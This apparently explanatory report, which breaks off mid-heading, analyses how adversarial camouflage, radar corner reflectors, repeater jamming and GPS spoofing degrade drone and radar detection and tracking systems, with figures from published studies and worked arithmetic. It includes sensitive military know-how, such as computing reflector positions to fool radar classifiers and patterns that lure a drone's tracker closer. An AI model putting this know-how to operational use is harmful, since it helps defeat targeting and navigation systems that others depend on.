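Green paint makes a truck harder for people to see, while stripes make it easier to see. Whether the stripes are worth using depends on how Blue's crews use their detection software. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector finds 70 percent of plain trucks and 40 percent of striped ones. If software alone selects targets, or the operator looks only at the boxes it draws, the stripes cut the share of trucks found from 70 to 40 percent.

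Now suppose that the operator also watches the whole picture and would notice 30 percent of plain trucks and 60 percent of striped ones without help. A truck escapes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the share found is

1 − (1 − *d*) × (1 − *h*)

where *d* is the detector's rate and *h* the operator's. For plain trucks that is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 79 percent, and for striped ones 1 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 76 percent. The paint has almost no value left. Blue can therefore defeat a conspicuous pattern without touching its model, simply by having someone watch the video, if it has enough people. Red needs a pattern that lowers both rates, or at least lowers the detector's without raising the operator's.

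Three papers from 2026 look for patterns of this kind by adding a rule to the optimisation that keeps the result close to ordinary camouflage or to the surroundings. Two of them also test unoptimised patterns in the same style, which makes it possible to separate the effect of blending in from the effect of attacking the network.

| Test | AP, no pattern | AP, same style without optimisation | AP, optimised |
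|---|---|---|---|
| Splinter patterns on rendered people, YOLOv10 | – | 59–70 | 26–29 |
| Recoloured vehicles in everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN | 86 | 65–67 | 15–17 |
| Recoloured cars in aerial photographs, Faster R-CNN | 98 | 77–92 | 18–28 |

The first row uses a stricter form of AP, so its numbers are comparable only with one another. In all three tests, optimisation caused most of the drop in AP. On the aerial photographs, recolouring the cars to blend in lowered the detector's AP by 6 to 21 points, and attacking the network as well lowered it by another 50 to 74. Painting trucks to match the landscape therefore gives some protection from detectors, but much less than the best digital attacks achieve.

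#### Splinter patterns

The Fraunhofer team's patterns gave a large gain with all five colour palettes on rendered people dressed entirely in them, as the first row shows. When the team pasted the patterns as patches onto people in everyday photographs, AP fell only from 45 to between 39 and 42, so coverage evidently matters a great deal.

The paper describes the optimised patterns as indistinguishable to a human observer from random ones of the same type. That is plausible, since both consist of angular patches in the same colours, but their similarity doesn't show that either is hard to spot in a landscape. The researchers ran no tests with human viewers, printed no fabric, and explicitly make no claim of physical stealth.

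#### Recoloured vehicles

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory built two versions of their recolouring software. One copies the area immediately around the vehicle. The other copies something typical of the whole scene, such as grass in the countryside or buildings in a city, so the vehicle could keep the same paint as it moves.

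The team tested the second version on two vehicles for each of five kinds of scene, using an image editor to move each vehicle into five new backgrounds without changing its colours. Faster R-CNN's AP was 99.5 for the plain vehicles and 38.2 for the camouflaged ones. The camouflage kept much of its effect, though AP was higher than the 17 measured on everyday photographs with the camouflage in its original place.

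The human studies tested taste more than visibility. In the first, participants saw a photograph with the vehicle's position marked and chose which of three recoloured versions, one from the new method and two from competing methods, best matched a reference area. They chose the new method in 53 percent of cases when the reference was the immediate surroundings and in 85 percent when it was a typical object of the scene. In the second, participants picked the most natural-looking vehicle from versions made with and without parts of the method. They chose the full method 71 percent of the time on aerial photographs and 95 percent on everyday ones. No participant had to find a vehicle whose position they didn't know, as a drone operator must.

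The physical test was small too. In a nearly dark room, the team projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long and photographed them with a phone. The detector missed the vehicles in all 15 pictures, but the team counted a vehicle as found only if the detector's confidence was above 0.948 for the aerial scenes or 0.806 for the others. Some camouflaged vehicles may have scored as high as about 0.55 in the aerial scenes and 0.71 in the others, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 might have reported them.

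#### Clothing for people

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents clothing meant to hide a soldier from drones. The image generator starts from a word such as "trunk" (of a tree), and the optimisation pushes the colours towards a military palette that includes jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. It also keeps local contrast near a chosen level, because effective military patterns have moderate contrast at several scales.

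They counted how often a detector missed the person wearing the clothes in simulated images.

| Detector | Misses, pattern made on Faster R-CNN | Misses, pattern made on YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |
| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |

The comparison does not include ordinary camouflage clothing, so it can't show how much of the effect a standard uniform would achieve. For YOLOv9 that share is probably small, since two of the four older adversarial patterns in the same test hid the wearer in only about 0.1 percent of cases. During training, the simulated cameras viewed people from only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, whereas a drone overhead views them from almost directly above.

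Yan and colleagues also printed a pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone outdoors. They report that it still worked on five detectors as the distance, angle and pose changed. For human viewers, they only calculated the clothing's colour similarity to its surroundings, which was 75 percent with the rule for natural colours and 64 percent without it. They did not test whether people could spot the wearer.

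A detector could in principle stand in for human viewers in such studies. The Fraunhofer paper cites Van der Burg and colleagues, who found in 2025 that ordinary networks such as YOLO give a usable estimate of how well camouflage hides someone from people. The estimates went wrong at close range, where high contrast and shape-breaking elements strongly affected both people and networks. The method also doesn't suit a pattern optimised to fool networks, because a low detection score could mean that the pattern is hard to see or only that it fooled the network. Testing whether such a pattern works on people requires human viewers, a time limit and pictures in which they don't know where to look.

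## How distance, repeated looks and several sensors weaken a physical attack

Researchers photographed most of the computed textures described above from no more than about 15 metres away, or the equivalent distance for a scale model. A military drone views its target from much farther away, records many frames a second, and may work alongside a radar or another drone. The distance, the repeated looks and the extra sensors all make Red's attack harder, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much.

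### Pixels on the target

For a camera pointing straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

ground per pixel = height × pixel pitch / focal length

Focal length determines how strongly a lens magnifies, and pixel pitch is the width of one light-sensitive cell on the camera's chip. With a focal length of 8 mm and a pixel pitch of 2 µm, one pixel covers 7.5 mm of ground from 30 metres up, so a patch one metre wide spans about 133 pixels. From 120 metres, one pixel covers 3 cm and the patch spans only about 33. The patch's image shrinks in both width and height, so it fills one sixteenth as many pixels.

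Each camera pixel averages the colours it covers, so from 120 metres red and green stripes one centimetre wide blur into brown, and the camera can barely separate stripes three centimetres wide. The attacker can use a coarser pattern, but the optimisation then has about 1,100 blocks of colour to adjust instead of 17,700.

The detector may receive less detail than the camera records. If its input is 640 pixels wide, the software shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide frame to a third of its width, leaving 11 pixels across the patch. A slanted view reduces the detail further. At 60 degrees from the vertical and the same height, the camera is twice as far from the patch and a flat roof appears half as deep, so the patch covers an eighth of the pixels it would cover from directly above.

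Distance also makes detection harder for Blue, since the truck shrinks along with its paint. But it weakens the attack more, because a detector can recognise a truck from its outline and shadow in a few dozen pixels, while a computed pattern needs much finer detail. An attack that works only from 30 metres does not help hide a truck that the drone has already found from 400 metres.

### RAND's desert trial

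In the 2022 RAND study, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches outdoors by driving a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). Red knew everything about the three detectors, which the team trained on satellite images, photographs from aircraft and drone pictures of a Humvee. When the team pasted the patches into images digitally, detection scores fell almost to zero.

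The printed patches did much less. At about 100 feet (30 metres), they made the detectors draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Above that height, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the patches had no effect. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Red would need patches the size of football fields.

The team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), is more negative, as the team could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts probably differ in what they count as an effect. The patches were supposed to produce many false boxes within their own area and suppress detection of neighbouring objects, so two boxes on one Jeep would fall well short.

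The same paper also gives good reasons not to generalise from the trial. One patch was 160 pixels wide and designed for satellite images in which a pixel covers 30 cm, so at its intended scale it would have been 48 metres wide. The team printed it 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that width. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled the attack. The team optimised only one patch for a range of sizes, and it did no better.

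With the 8 mm lens of the earlier example, a 1.2-metre patch spans 160 pixels at almost exactly 100 feet and 40 pixels at 400 feet. RAND's drone may have had a different lens, but the 100-foot limit could be the height above which these patches appeared smaller than their designed size.

The detectors were also weak. The one trained on satellite images scored an average precision of 5 on its own test set, against about 22 for the dataset publishers' baseline model, and it often mistook the Jeep for a building. The trial is good evidence that a patch designed at one scale fails at another, but much weaker evidence about how a pattern designed for the height at which Blue's drones fly would perform.

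### Other tests from the air

A flight test from the previous year qualifies RAND's result. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from above in a street and a car park. They designed the patches using full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3, and pictures of both sites.

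The patches cut the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object, to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal value. A score of 0.9 would fall to 0.18 in the best case for Red and to 0.67 in the worst, which would still count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5. Both extremes came from the same white car, in a shaded street and in a sunny car park. Covering the roof with any pattern would probably have caused some of the drop. The researchers did not test a random pattern from the air, but in their digital tests random patterns cut the score by 29 percent in the street and 51 percent in the car park, compared with 71 and 88 percent for the optimised ones.

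*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives the camera heights as about 40 metres for the street and 60 metres for the car park, both above RAND's limit. Its table of outdoor results repeats the figures of Du and colleagues, so it isn't a second flight test, although Shrestha and colleagues count it as an independent study. In Woo and Lee's new digital tests, strips laid on the ground around a car cut the score by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a patch on the roof. Outdoors the strips did worse than the roof patch, probably because small errors in placing them matter, and a moving truck can't take them along.

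Shrestha and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how the effect fades with height, using a simulated city. They tested a two-metre decal against a segmentation model they had used to design it, with the camera pointing almost straight down.

| Camera height | Vehicles missed because of the decal |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Each row is based on 55 to 68 views of only three vehicles, so the figures are rough, but the trend is steep. The decal's effect also fell as the camera moved away from the vertical, dropping from 29 percent within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60. In the printed test, the decal succeeded in only one picture, taken at an equivalent height of less than 19 metres.

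Patterns that cover the whole vehicle may work at longer range, since they fill more pixels. In simulation, *ComplicitSplat* (2025) measured the average precision of several detectors on a camouflaged car from average heights of 12 to 30 metres. The camouflage lowered average precision by 19 to 30 points at every height, with no sign of weakening as height increased. But the detectors were already poor at finding the plain car, with scores of 22 to 44. None of these tests comes near the range at which a Hornet acquires its target. A small patch is almost certainly useless there, but nobody has published a measurement for a coarse pattern that is designed for that range and covers a whole truck.

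Zhang and colleagues suggest that Blue can also defend itself by running the detector on each frame at several sizes and combining the results, because a pattern that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. This takes more computing power, which is limited on a small drone, and each extra pass adds false alarms. A pattern that Red has optimised over many distances would be harder to catch this way than RAND's patches were.

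### Repeated looks

A drone's camera takes about 30 frames a second, and Red has to fool the detector in nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a pattern that works in 99 percent of frames lets the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They consider this enough for good software to track it. In general, the average wait for a detection is

wait = 1 / ((1 − *s*) × *n*)

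where *s* is the pattern's success rate and *n* is the number of independent looks per second. With *s* = 0.99 and *n* = 30, the wait is 3.3 seconds.

The RAND study relies on the assumption that the looks are independent, which it states only in an endnote. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same truck in the same light from almost the same angle, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will very probably fool it in the next. The table shows what happens to a truck driving at 50 km/h if fewer of the looks are independent.

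| Independent looks per second | Average wait | Distance driven | Chance of a full minute unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 s | 46 m | 1 in 70 million |
| 5 | 20 s | 280 m | 5% |
| 1 | 100 s | 1.4 km | 55% |

The published tests point towards the lower rows. In the printed test by Shrestha and colleagues, almost all of the small average drop in the detector's confidence came from one of seven camera positions. The white car filmed by Du and colleagues was likewise hard to detect in one place and easy in another. Success seems to depend more on the situation than on the individual frame. In the extreme case, a pattern could fool the detector for as long as the angle and light stay the same, so a hovering drone could film the truck for minutes without improving its chance of detecting it.

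Blue can get more independent looks at the truck by circling it, changing height or sending another drone from a different side. These change the viewing angle, and zooming changes the scale.

A single detection may not be enough to start a track, because trackers often wait for several detections close together to avoid following false targets such as sheds. If a tracker needs three detections within five frames and the frames are independent, a pattern that works in 99 percent of frames would make Blue wait about an hour and a half. If frames instead succeed or fail together in one-second blocks, a failure of the pattern produces 30 detections in a row, and the track starts after 100 seconds on average. Correlation between frames therefore hurts Blue if one detection is enough and helps it if the tracker needs several.

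Red's success rate per look matters more than any of this. If a pattern works in 70 percent of looks, a drone will detect the truck after 3.3 seconds on average, even with only one independent look a second. A drone flying at 100 km/h with a view 460 metres wide keeps a parked truck in the picture for about 16 seconds. In that time it would almost certainly find the truck if the pattern worked in 70 percent of looks, but would have only a 15 percent chance if the pattern worked in 99 percent. No published outdoor test from the air has come close to a 99 percent success rate.

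### Several sensors

Paint that fools a camera doesn't affect radar, and neither paint nor a radar-absorbing net stops a truck's radio from transmitting. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining cameras, radar and signals intelligence (intercepting enemy transmissions). How much this helps depends on how Blue combines them.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies on attacking the sensors of self-driving cars, distinguishes two ways of combining sensors. In early fusion, one network receives the data from all the sensors together. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software matches the detectors' boxes, typically if they overlap by more than a set amount. A pattern that splits the camera's box in two, as RAND's did at 100 feet, might prevent a match even though both sensors have found the truck.

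Once the software has matched the boxes, it needs a rule for deciding whether a truck is present. Suppose the camera and the radar each find 80 percent of plain trucks, while signals intelligence finds 30 percent because many trucks keep their radios off. Suppose also that all three sources each raise a false alarm on 5 percent of empty stretches of road, and that their errors are independent. Red's paint then cuts the camera's detection rate to 20 percent.

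| Rule | Plain trucks found | Painted trucks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Two of the three sensors must agree | 74% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor is enough | 97% | 89% | 14% |

Majority voting among the sensors gives very few false alarms, but paint that fools only the camera still halves the share of trucks found. If a detection by any one sensor is enough, the paint hardly matters, but Blue must check twenty times as many false alarms. A good system would weigh each sensor's evidence differently. Radio silence is weak evidence that a truck is absent, while a strong radar return from a road where the camera shows nothing is a reason to send another drone.

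#### The Uber crash

Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident to show that voting can fail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, which the RAND study draws on, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she was about to cross the car's path.

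Zhang and colleagues note that two of the three sensors failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. One unusual object can therefore confuse several sensors at once, which would break the independence assumed in the table. But by their reading, Uber's system wasn't voting. It seems to have trusted whichever sensor reported something at the time, and its worst fault was in how it kept track of objects over time. The crash better supports their other recommendation, to keep a running list of objects and match every new detection to it, whatever class the detector assigns. A tracker that did this would also keep tracking a painted truck that the detector labels a truck in one frame and a shed in the next.

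#### Attacks on fused sensors

The RAND study described adversarial attacks as limited to one kind of sensor at a time, which was already out of date in 2022. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which a single 3D-printed object evaded every camera-lidar fusion detector they tried. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar returns, so one optimisation can work on both. The survey also cites a 2024 study that used one object against camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

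Attackers can sometimes fool a system that combines a camera and lidar by attacking only the lidar. A camera shows an object's direction but not its distance, so everything inside a long pyramid of space fits the same box in the picture. Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) added false lidar points within such a pyramid, so the points agreed with the camera's picture. The attack succeeded against all eight widely used perception programs they tested, some of which used lidar alone and some both sensors.

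A system that combines sensors can also be vulnerable through its weakest one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five programs that combine the two sensors and found that moderate changes to the camera images alone severely degraded them. A network that has learned to rely mainly on the camera will keep doing so when the camera is wrong. The study recommends estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against one another, and switching to a fallback when one degrades badly.

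All of this evidence comes from research on cars and applies only partly to the battlefield. Khan and colleagues left drones out of their review because drone perception systems can be very different from those of cars, and are sometimes simpler. In a war, the camera and the radar may sit on different aircraft and observe the road minutes apart, which makes it harder for Red to build one object that fools both, but also harder for Blue to match their reports. Red can affect radar by cruder means, such as metal reflectors. The multi-layer nets and thermal covers that armies already own also work against several sensors without any optimisation.

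### The final approach

Most of these protections weaken once a strike drone has locked on and is flying at its target. With the 8 mm lens, a one-metre patch grows from 10 pixels at 400 metres to 133 at 30 metres, so the camera can resolve finer patterns. The drone flies straight at the truck and sees it from nearly the same direction throughout, so its frames are less independent. A cheap drone may carry only cameras, and at 100 km/h it covers the 400 metres in 14 seconds, which leaves little time to consult another sensor or an operator.

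Repeated looks help Blue during the search, because Red has to fool the detector every time. During the approach they help Red, because Red succeeds if Blue's tracker loses the target even once for long enough. If the tracker has a 95 percent chance of keeping the target through each second, it has a 49 percent chance of keeping it for all 14 seconds.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) showed that a printed pattern can mislead a drone's tracker at short range while the drone is reacting to it. They used an umbrella with a computed pattern against drones that follow a person. The tracker compares each new frame with a stored picture of the target and draws a box around the best match. To keep its distance, the drone flies forwards when the box gets smaller and backwards when it gets larger. The pattern makes the tracker draw the box too small, so the drone moves closer.

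If a drone is set to stay 20 metres from its target and the pattern always halves the bounding box, the drone stops at 10 metres, where the halved box is the size it should be at 20. To pull the drone closer, the pattern has to shrink the box more as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern for a sequence of decreasing distances. They also made the false boxes change smoothly, which got them past defences that check for sudden jumps.

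The umbrella worked every time on a drone the researchers had built, with a tracker they knew completely. It also led to the capture or crash of consumer drones from DJI and HoverAir whose software they had no access to. So the attack can transfer to an unknown tracker at this range, and checking consecutive frames for consistency is not a sufficient defence on its own.

A strike drone, by contrast, is meant to reach its target, so drawing it closer gains Red nothing. Red would have to push the tracking box sideways or make the tracker lose the truck. Xie and colleagues mainly studied tracking within 20 metres, which a drone at 100 km/h crosses in about 0.7 seconds. A pattern that starts to work only at that range would probably be too late to save a truck, unless the truck is moving fast across the drone's path.

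## Spoofing radar, navigation and signal sensors

Paint and printed patterns affect only cameras. To mislead a radar, a navigation receiver, a laser scanner or a radio listening post, Red has to change the signal that reaches it.

People often confuse two kinds of attack on sensor systems. Red can deceive the sensor, so that the recording is false and misleads even a trained analyst. Or it can exploit the classifier, the network that labels the recording, while an analyst would still read the recording correctly. Arif's 2025 essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, lists spoofed radars alongside misclassified surveillance data as dangers of adversarial AI. But armies were already deceiving radars in the Second World War, when no neural network processed the signals.

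The distinction determines Blue's remedy. Retraining can repair a classifier when the correct answer is still in the data, but if the recording is false, Blue needs a better sensor or a second one. The distinction also affects what Red has to know, as the table shows.

| Technique | What it misleads | What Red needs |
|---|---|---|
| Metal reflectors on or near a vehicle | The radar picture, or only the classifier if the reflectors are small | Its own vehicle; a stand-in model to compute the best positions |
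| Repeater that returns altered radar pulses | The sensor | Line of sight to the radar, a copy of its pulse, exact timing |
| Counterfeit satellite-navigation signals | The receiver | Line of sight, enough power, the public signal format |
| Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | The sensor | Line of sight and the right wavelength; timing, to place false points |
| Altered speech | Mostly the classifier | Its own transmitter |
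| Computed changes to a radio signal | The classifier | Its own transmitter and a stand-in model |

### How a radar picture forms

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures from radio echoes, at night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it flies past a scene, and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object. To separate two objects at slightly different distances, the radar has to use a wide band of frequencies:

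smallest separable distance = *c* / 2*B*

where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, a study of attacks on radar classifiers, simulated a radar with a bandwidth of 591 MHz, which gives about 25 centimetres.

The brightness of a point depends on how much of the pulse comes back. A smooth road reflects the pulse away like a mirror and looks dark. Vehicles look bright because they have many metal faces at right angles. If a pulse travelling in the direction (*x*, *y*, *z*) hits three such faces in turn, each face reverses one part of its direction:

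(*x*, *y*, *z*) → (−*x*, *y*, *z*) → (−*x*, −*y*, *z*) → (−*x*, −*y*, −*z*)

A corner reflector is a metal object with three faces at right angles to one another, which send a radar pulse straight back to the radar. Small boats carry corner reflectors so that they show up on ships' radar. Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculated that a reflector about a foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, which is enough to obscure nearby objects.

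### Reflectors on vehicles

In 2022 the RAND team simulated the echo of such a reflector and added it to radar images from MSTAR, a US collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle. The team used a version that places the vehicles in larger landscapes. A detector had to find each vehicle and identify its type.

| Reflectors | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 57 |
| One at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
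| Placed at random in the scene | 57 |
| One at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

Bright spots elsewhere in the picture did not confuse the detector. Retraining worked, so enough of the vehicle's own echo must have remained for the network to learn from. The reflector had therefore mostly exploited the classifier, though no one had computed where to place it. Zhang and colleagues expected that larger reflectors could hide a vehicle completely, which would deceive the sensor, but they did not test this. They considered small reflectors a poor choice for Red because a bright spot attracts attention and Blue can send a camera to look.

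However, the retrained detector faced the same reflector in the same place, and Red can move it. Lemeire and colleagues used a computer search to find the reflector positions and angles that best fool a classifier when the radar's viewing direction is unknown. A reflector returns a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so four can cover every direction. The classifier was correct on 99.6 percent of ordinary test pictures. The table shows how many of those correct answers became wrong when simulated reflectors 30 centimetres wide were added.

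| Reflectors | Pictures that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Four, random positions | 7.4% |
| Three, computed positions | 40.7% |
| Four, computed positions | 69.1% |
| Eight, computed positions | 82.2% |
| One, radar's direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, radar's direction known exactly | Up to 99.2% |

The gap between random and computed positions shows that most of the effect comes from the classifier. The last figure overstates how well the attack works, because the researchers tested each reflector on the same image they had used to place it. Earlier studies had all assumed that Red knows the radar's direction.

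An error of this kind would not necessarily save the vehicle. The attack counts as successful if the classifier names any other type, but nine of the ten types are military vehicles (the tenth is a bulldozer). For example, a T-72 tank would still be a target if Blue's software reported it as an armoured personnel carrier.

Another weakness of this evidence is that MSTAR shows each type of vehicle in one physical scene at each viewing height, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found signs of this when it mapped which parts of a radar picture a classifier relied on. The background mattered more than the target. A classifier that has learned a vehicle's own shape might be harder or easier to fool, and tests on MSTAR can't show which.

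Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation ignores pulses that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, as well as the vehicle's radar shadow, which could hide a reflector from some directions. They also assume that Red knows the classifier and the radar's specifications. Reflector positions computed on one classifier fooled a second 76.9 percent of the time, but results for other pairs of classifiers were worse. The reflectors need exact placement, and the crew would have to realign them after the vehicle moves, so the method suits a parked vehicle better than a moving one. According to the paper, no one has yet shown an attack of this type against a radar in flight.

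Lemeire and colleagues agree with RAND that a person could easily see the bright spots, but they disagree on how much that matters. The Lemeire team argues that people find radar images hard to read, so Blue depends on software and Red has less need to be subtle. RAND counters that even simple software can easily find a bright spot. RAND is probably right about a vehicle in an empty field, but a reflector would be less conspicuous in a town full of metal corners.

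Armies also use reflectors in a way that involves no classifier. In 2022 Russia placed reflectors next to bridges in occupied Ukraine and moved barges covered in them alongside the Kerch Bridge to Crimea. TWZ's *Russia Is Building 'Ghost Bridges' With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* explains that a radar-guided missile might aim at the reflectors or have trouble picking out the span. The open-source analysis *OSINT* (2022) reported that the barges had gone by 10 September and judged them useless, since the HIMARS rockets and other weapons Ukraine was then using have no radar seekers. Red had complete access to the scene but prepared it for a sensor that Blue wasn't using.

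### False echoes from a transmitter

Red can also send signals of its own. A repeater receives a radar's pulse, stores a digital copy, alters it and sends it back. The copy is almost identical to a real echo, so it produces realistic false targets, according to *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023). The radar works out distance from delay, so holding the copy back for a time *t* makes a false object appear farther away by

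extra distance = *c* × *t* / 2

A delay of one microsecond adds 150 metres to an object's apparent range. The repeater can create a false object nearer than itself only by predicting the next pulse, which it can't do if the radar changes its pulses unpredictably. The paper's defence likewise varies the outgoing pulses and adjusts the processing to suppress copies.

Distance favours the transmitter. A real echo weakens on the way out and again on the way back, but the repeater's signal travels only one way. Its strength relative to the echo is therefore proportional to

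*R*² / *σ*

where *R* is the distance to the radar and *σ* is the target's radar cross-section. Doubling the distance makes the false signal four times as strong relative to the real one. As a radar gets closer, the real echo eventually becomes the stronger of the two.

A copy of the radar's pulse also needs far less power than noise. The radar squeezes each long pulse into a short spike, which strengthens any matching signal by a factor of about the pulse's length times its bandwidth. For the radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulated, that factor is 5 microseconds × 591 MHz, or about 3,000. Random noise gets no such gain, so a noise jammer would need about 3,000 times the power to produce an equally strong disturbance at one point.

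A repeater that sends back short slices of the pulse creates a row of false targets. Blue can't simply delete the strongest ones. *Anti-interrupted sampling repeater jamming via linear canonical Wigner distribution lightweight LFM detection* (2025) warns that a filter based on strength may remove the real target if the false signal is no stronger than the real echo. In simulations for *Photonic chip-based Reconfigurable Radar Compound Jamming Signal Generator* (2025), a dense grid of false points covered a large shape in a radar picture and made it unrecognisable. Against a tracking radar, a repeater can first return an echo at the correct distance and then delay it a little more each time, so that the tracker follows the false echo away from the target. But the repeater usually has to lie in almost the same direction as the target, as *AWSPNet* (2025) points out, so in practice Red has to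 carry it on the target or keep it close by.

Spoofing deceives the sensor, so a human analyst sees the same false objects as the software. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense for an army with a spoofing transmitter to use it for signals that fool only AI. They also noted that Red would have to track the radar very accurately.

A false object can still be detectable. *Deceptive Jamming in WLAN Sensing* (2024) describes indoor tests of false objects against a system that detects moving people by their effect on Wi-Fi signals. In one set-up, the system showed both the real person and a phantom as moving objects, and the researchers judged it almost completely deceived. But a real person's signal also reflects off walls, which produces fainter copies at slightly different speeds, and the phantom's copies all had the same speed. Blue could look for that difference.

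A second receiver in another place is a stronger check. Zefi et al., in *A deceptive jamming technique against bistatic synthetic aperture radar*, show that an echo with a fixed delay appears at a different position for each receiver and may fall outside the picture, whereas a real tank appears in the same place for all of them. They also derive a delay that keeps the false object inside every receiver's picture, but calculating it requires the receivers' positions. Red may not know the position of a receiver that only listens, because it emits no signal.

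#### Use in war, and a quieter variant

*Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) reports that in March 2022 US officials found Russian Iskander missiles releasing small decoys that send out radio signals to mislead radars. Evidence about satellites is less certain. On 23 and 24 November 2023 interference covered Sevastopol in pictures from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, and on the second day it hid the whole city. Naval News' *Russia's Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* attributes this to Russian jamming but adds that the satellite may not have been the main target. Satellites on a different frequency seemed unaffected, though the jammer may have been off when they passed. Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* is sceptical of a similar claim that Russia jammed Sentinel-1 on purpose. Whether or not the interference was deliberate,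 it appeared as a visible blur, so Blue would know it had lost the picture.

A more discreet attack would darken the target slightly. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) subtracted a computed pattern from radar pictures of ships to imitate a jammer that weakens parts of the echo. The average precision of YOLOv5 fell from 98 to 37. It missed 41 percent of the ships instead of 4 percent, and false alarms rose from about one in 23 pictures to one per picture. The pattern also worked on larger and newer YOLO models. The change is hard to see in the pictures, so the attack targets the classifier, although it would need a jammer.

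The test was entirely digital, and the physical version would be very difficult. To weaken an echo by adding a signal, Red has to send one that arrives out of step and cancels it. If the two are equally strong, what remains is

echo × 2 sin(*e* / 2)

where *e* is the timing error, expressed as an angle of the wave. With no error nothing remains, and with an error of 60 degrees the echo is as strong as before. Sentinel-1's waves are 5.5 centimetres long, so 60 degrees corresponds to about nine millimetres of travel. Red would have to know the distance to a passing satellite to within a few millimetres, or at least how it changes, and would also need a stand-in for Blue's detector. Filling the picture with false ships would be easier.

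### Counterfeit satellite navigation

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. A one-microsecond error in a travel time puts the distance off by 300 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with counterfeits (spoofing). The format of civilian signals is public, and Salkield, Smailes and colleagues (2023) note that cheap, off-the-shelf hardware is enough to spoof satellite navigation. Encrypted military signals are much harder to forge, but Red can still jam them.

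Spoofed navigation signals move a drone through its autopilot. Suppose a drone is exactly on its route, and counterfeit signals make it appear 300 metres to the right. The autopilot steers left until the reported position is back on the route, which leaves the drone 300 metres to the left. This involves no classifier. An operator who sees only the map gets the same false position, but one with a video link might notice that the landscape is wrong.

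Red needs only a line of sight and enough power for this, and doesn't need to know anything about Blue's AI. At Norway's annual Jammertest exercise in 2026, organisers spent 40 minutes feeding a helicopter's receiver a false track out to sea, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying*.

Both armies in Ukraine spoof satellite navigation on a large scale. From early November 2023, many ships in Sevastopol's harbour reported that they were at the city's airport, about eight kilometres to the north. Naval News calls this jamming, but a jammed receiver usually gives no position, so a shared false position looks more like spoofing. Ukraine's Lima system both jams and spoofs, with apparent success, and the headline of RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the errors. ABC News' *Operation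 False Target* cites an Associated Press analysis of Ukrainian military data from the second half of 2024, in which fewer than 6 percent of Russian drones hit a discernible target. Most of the rest crashed, were brought down by air defences or went off course because of electronic interference, but the analysis doesn't measure how much interference contributed.

*How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Lithuania described how Russia steers Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, apparently by spoofing.

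#### From satellites to cameras

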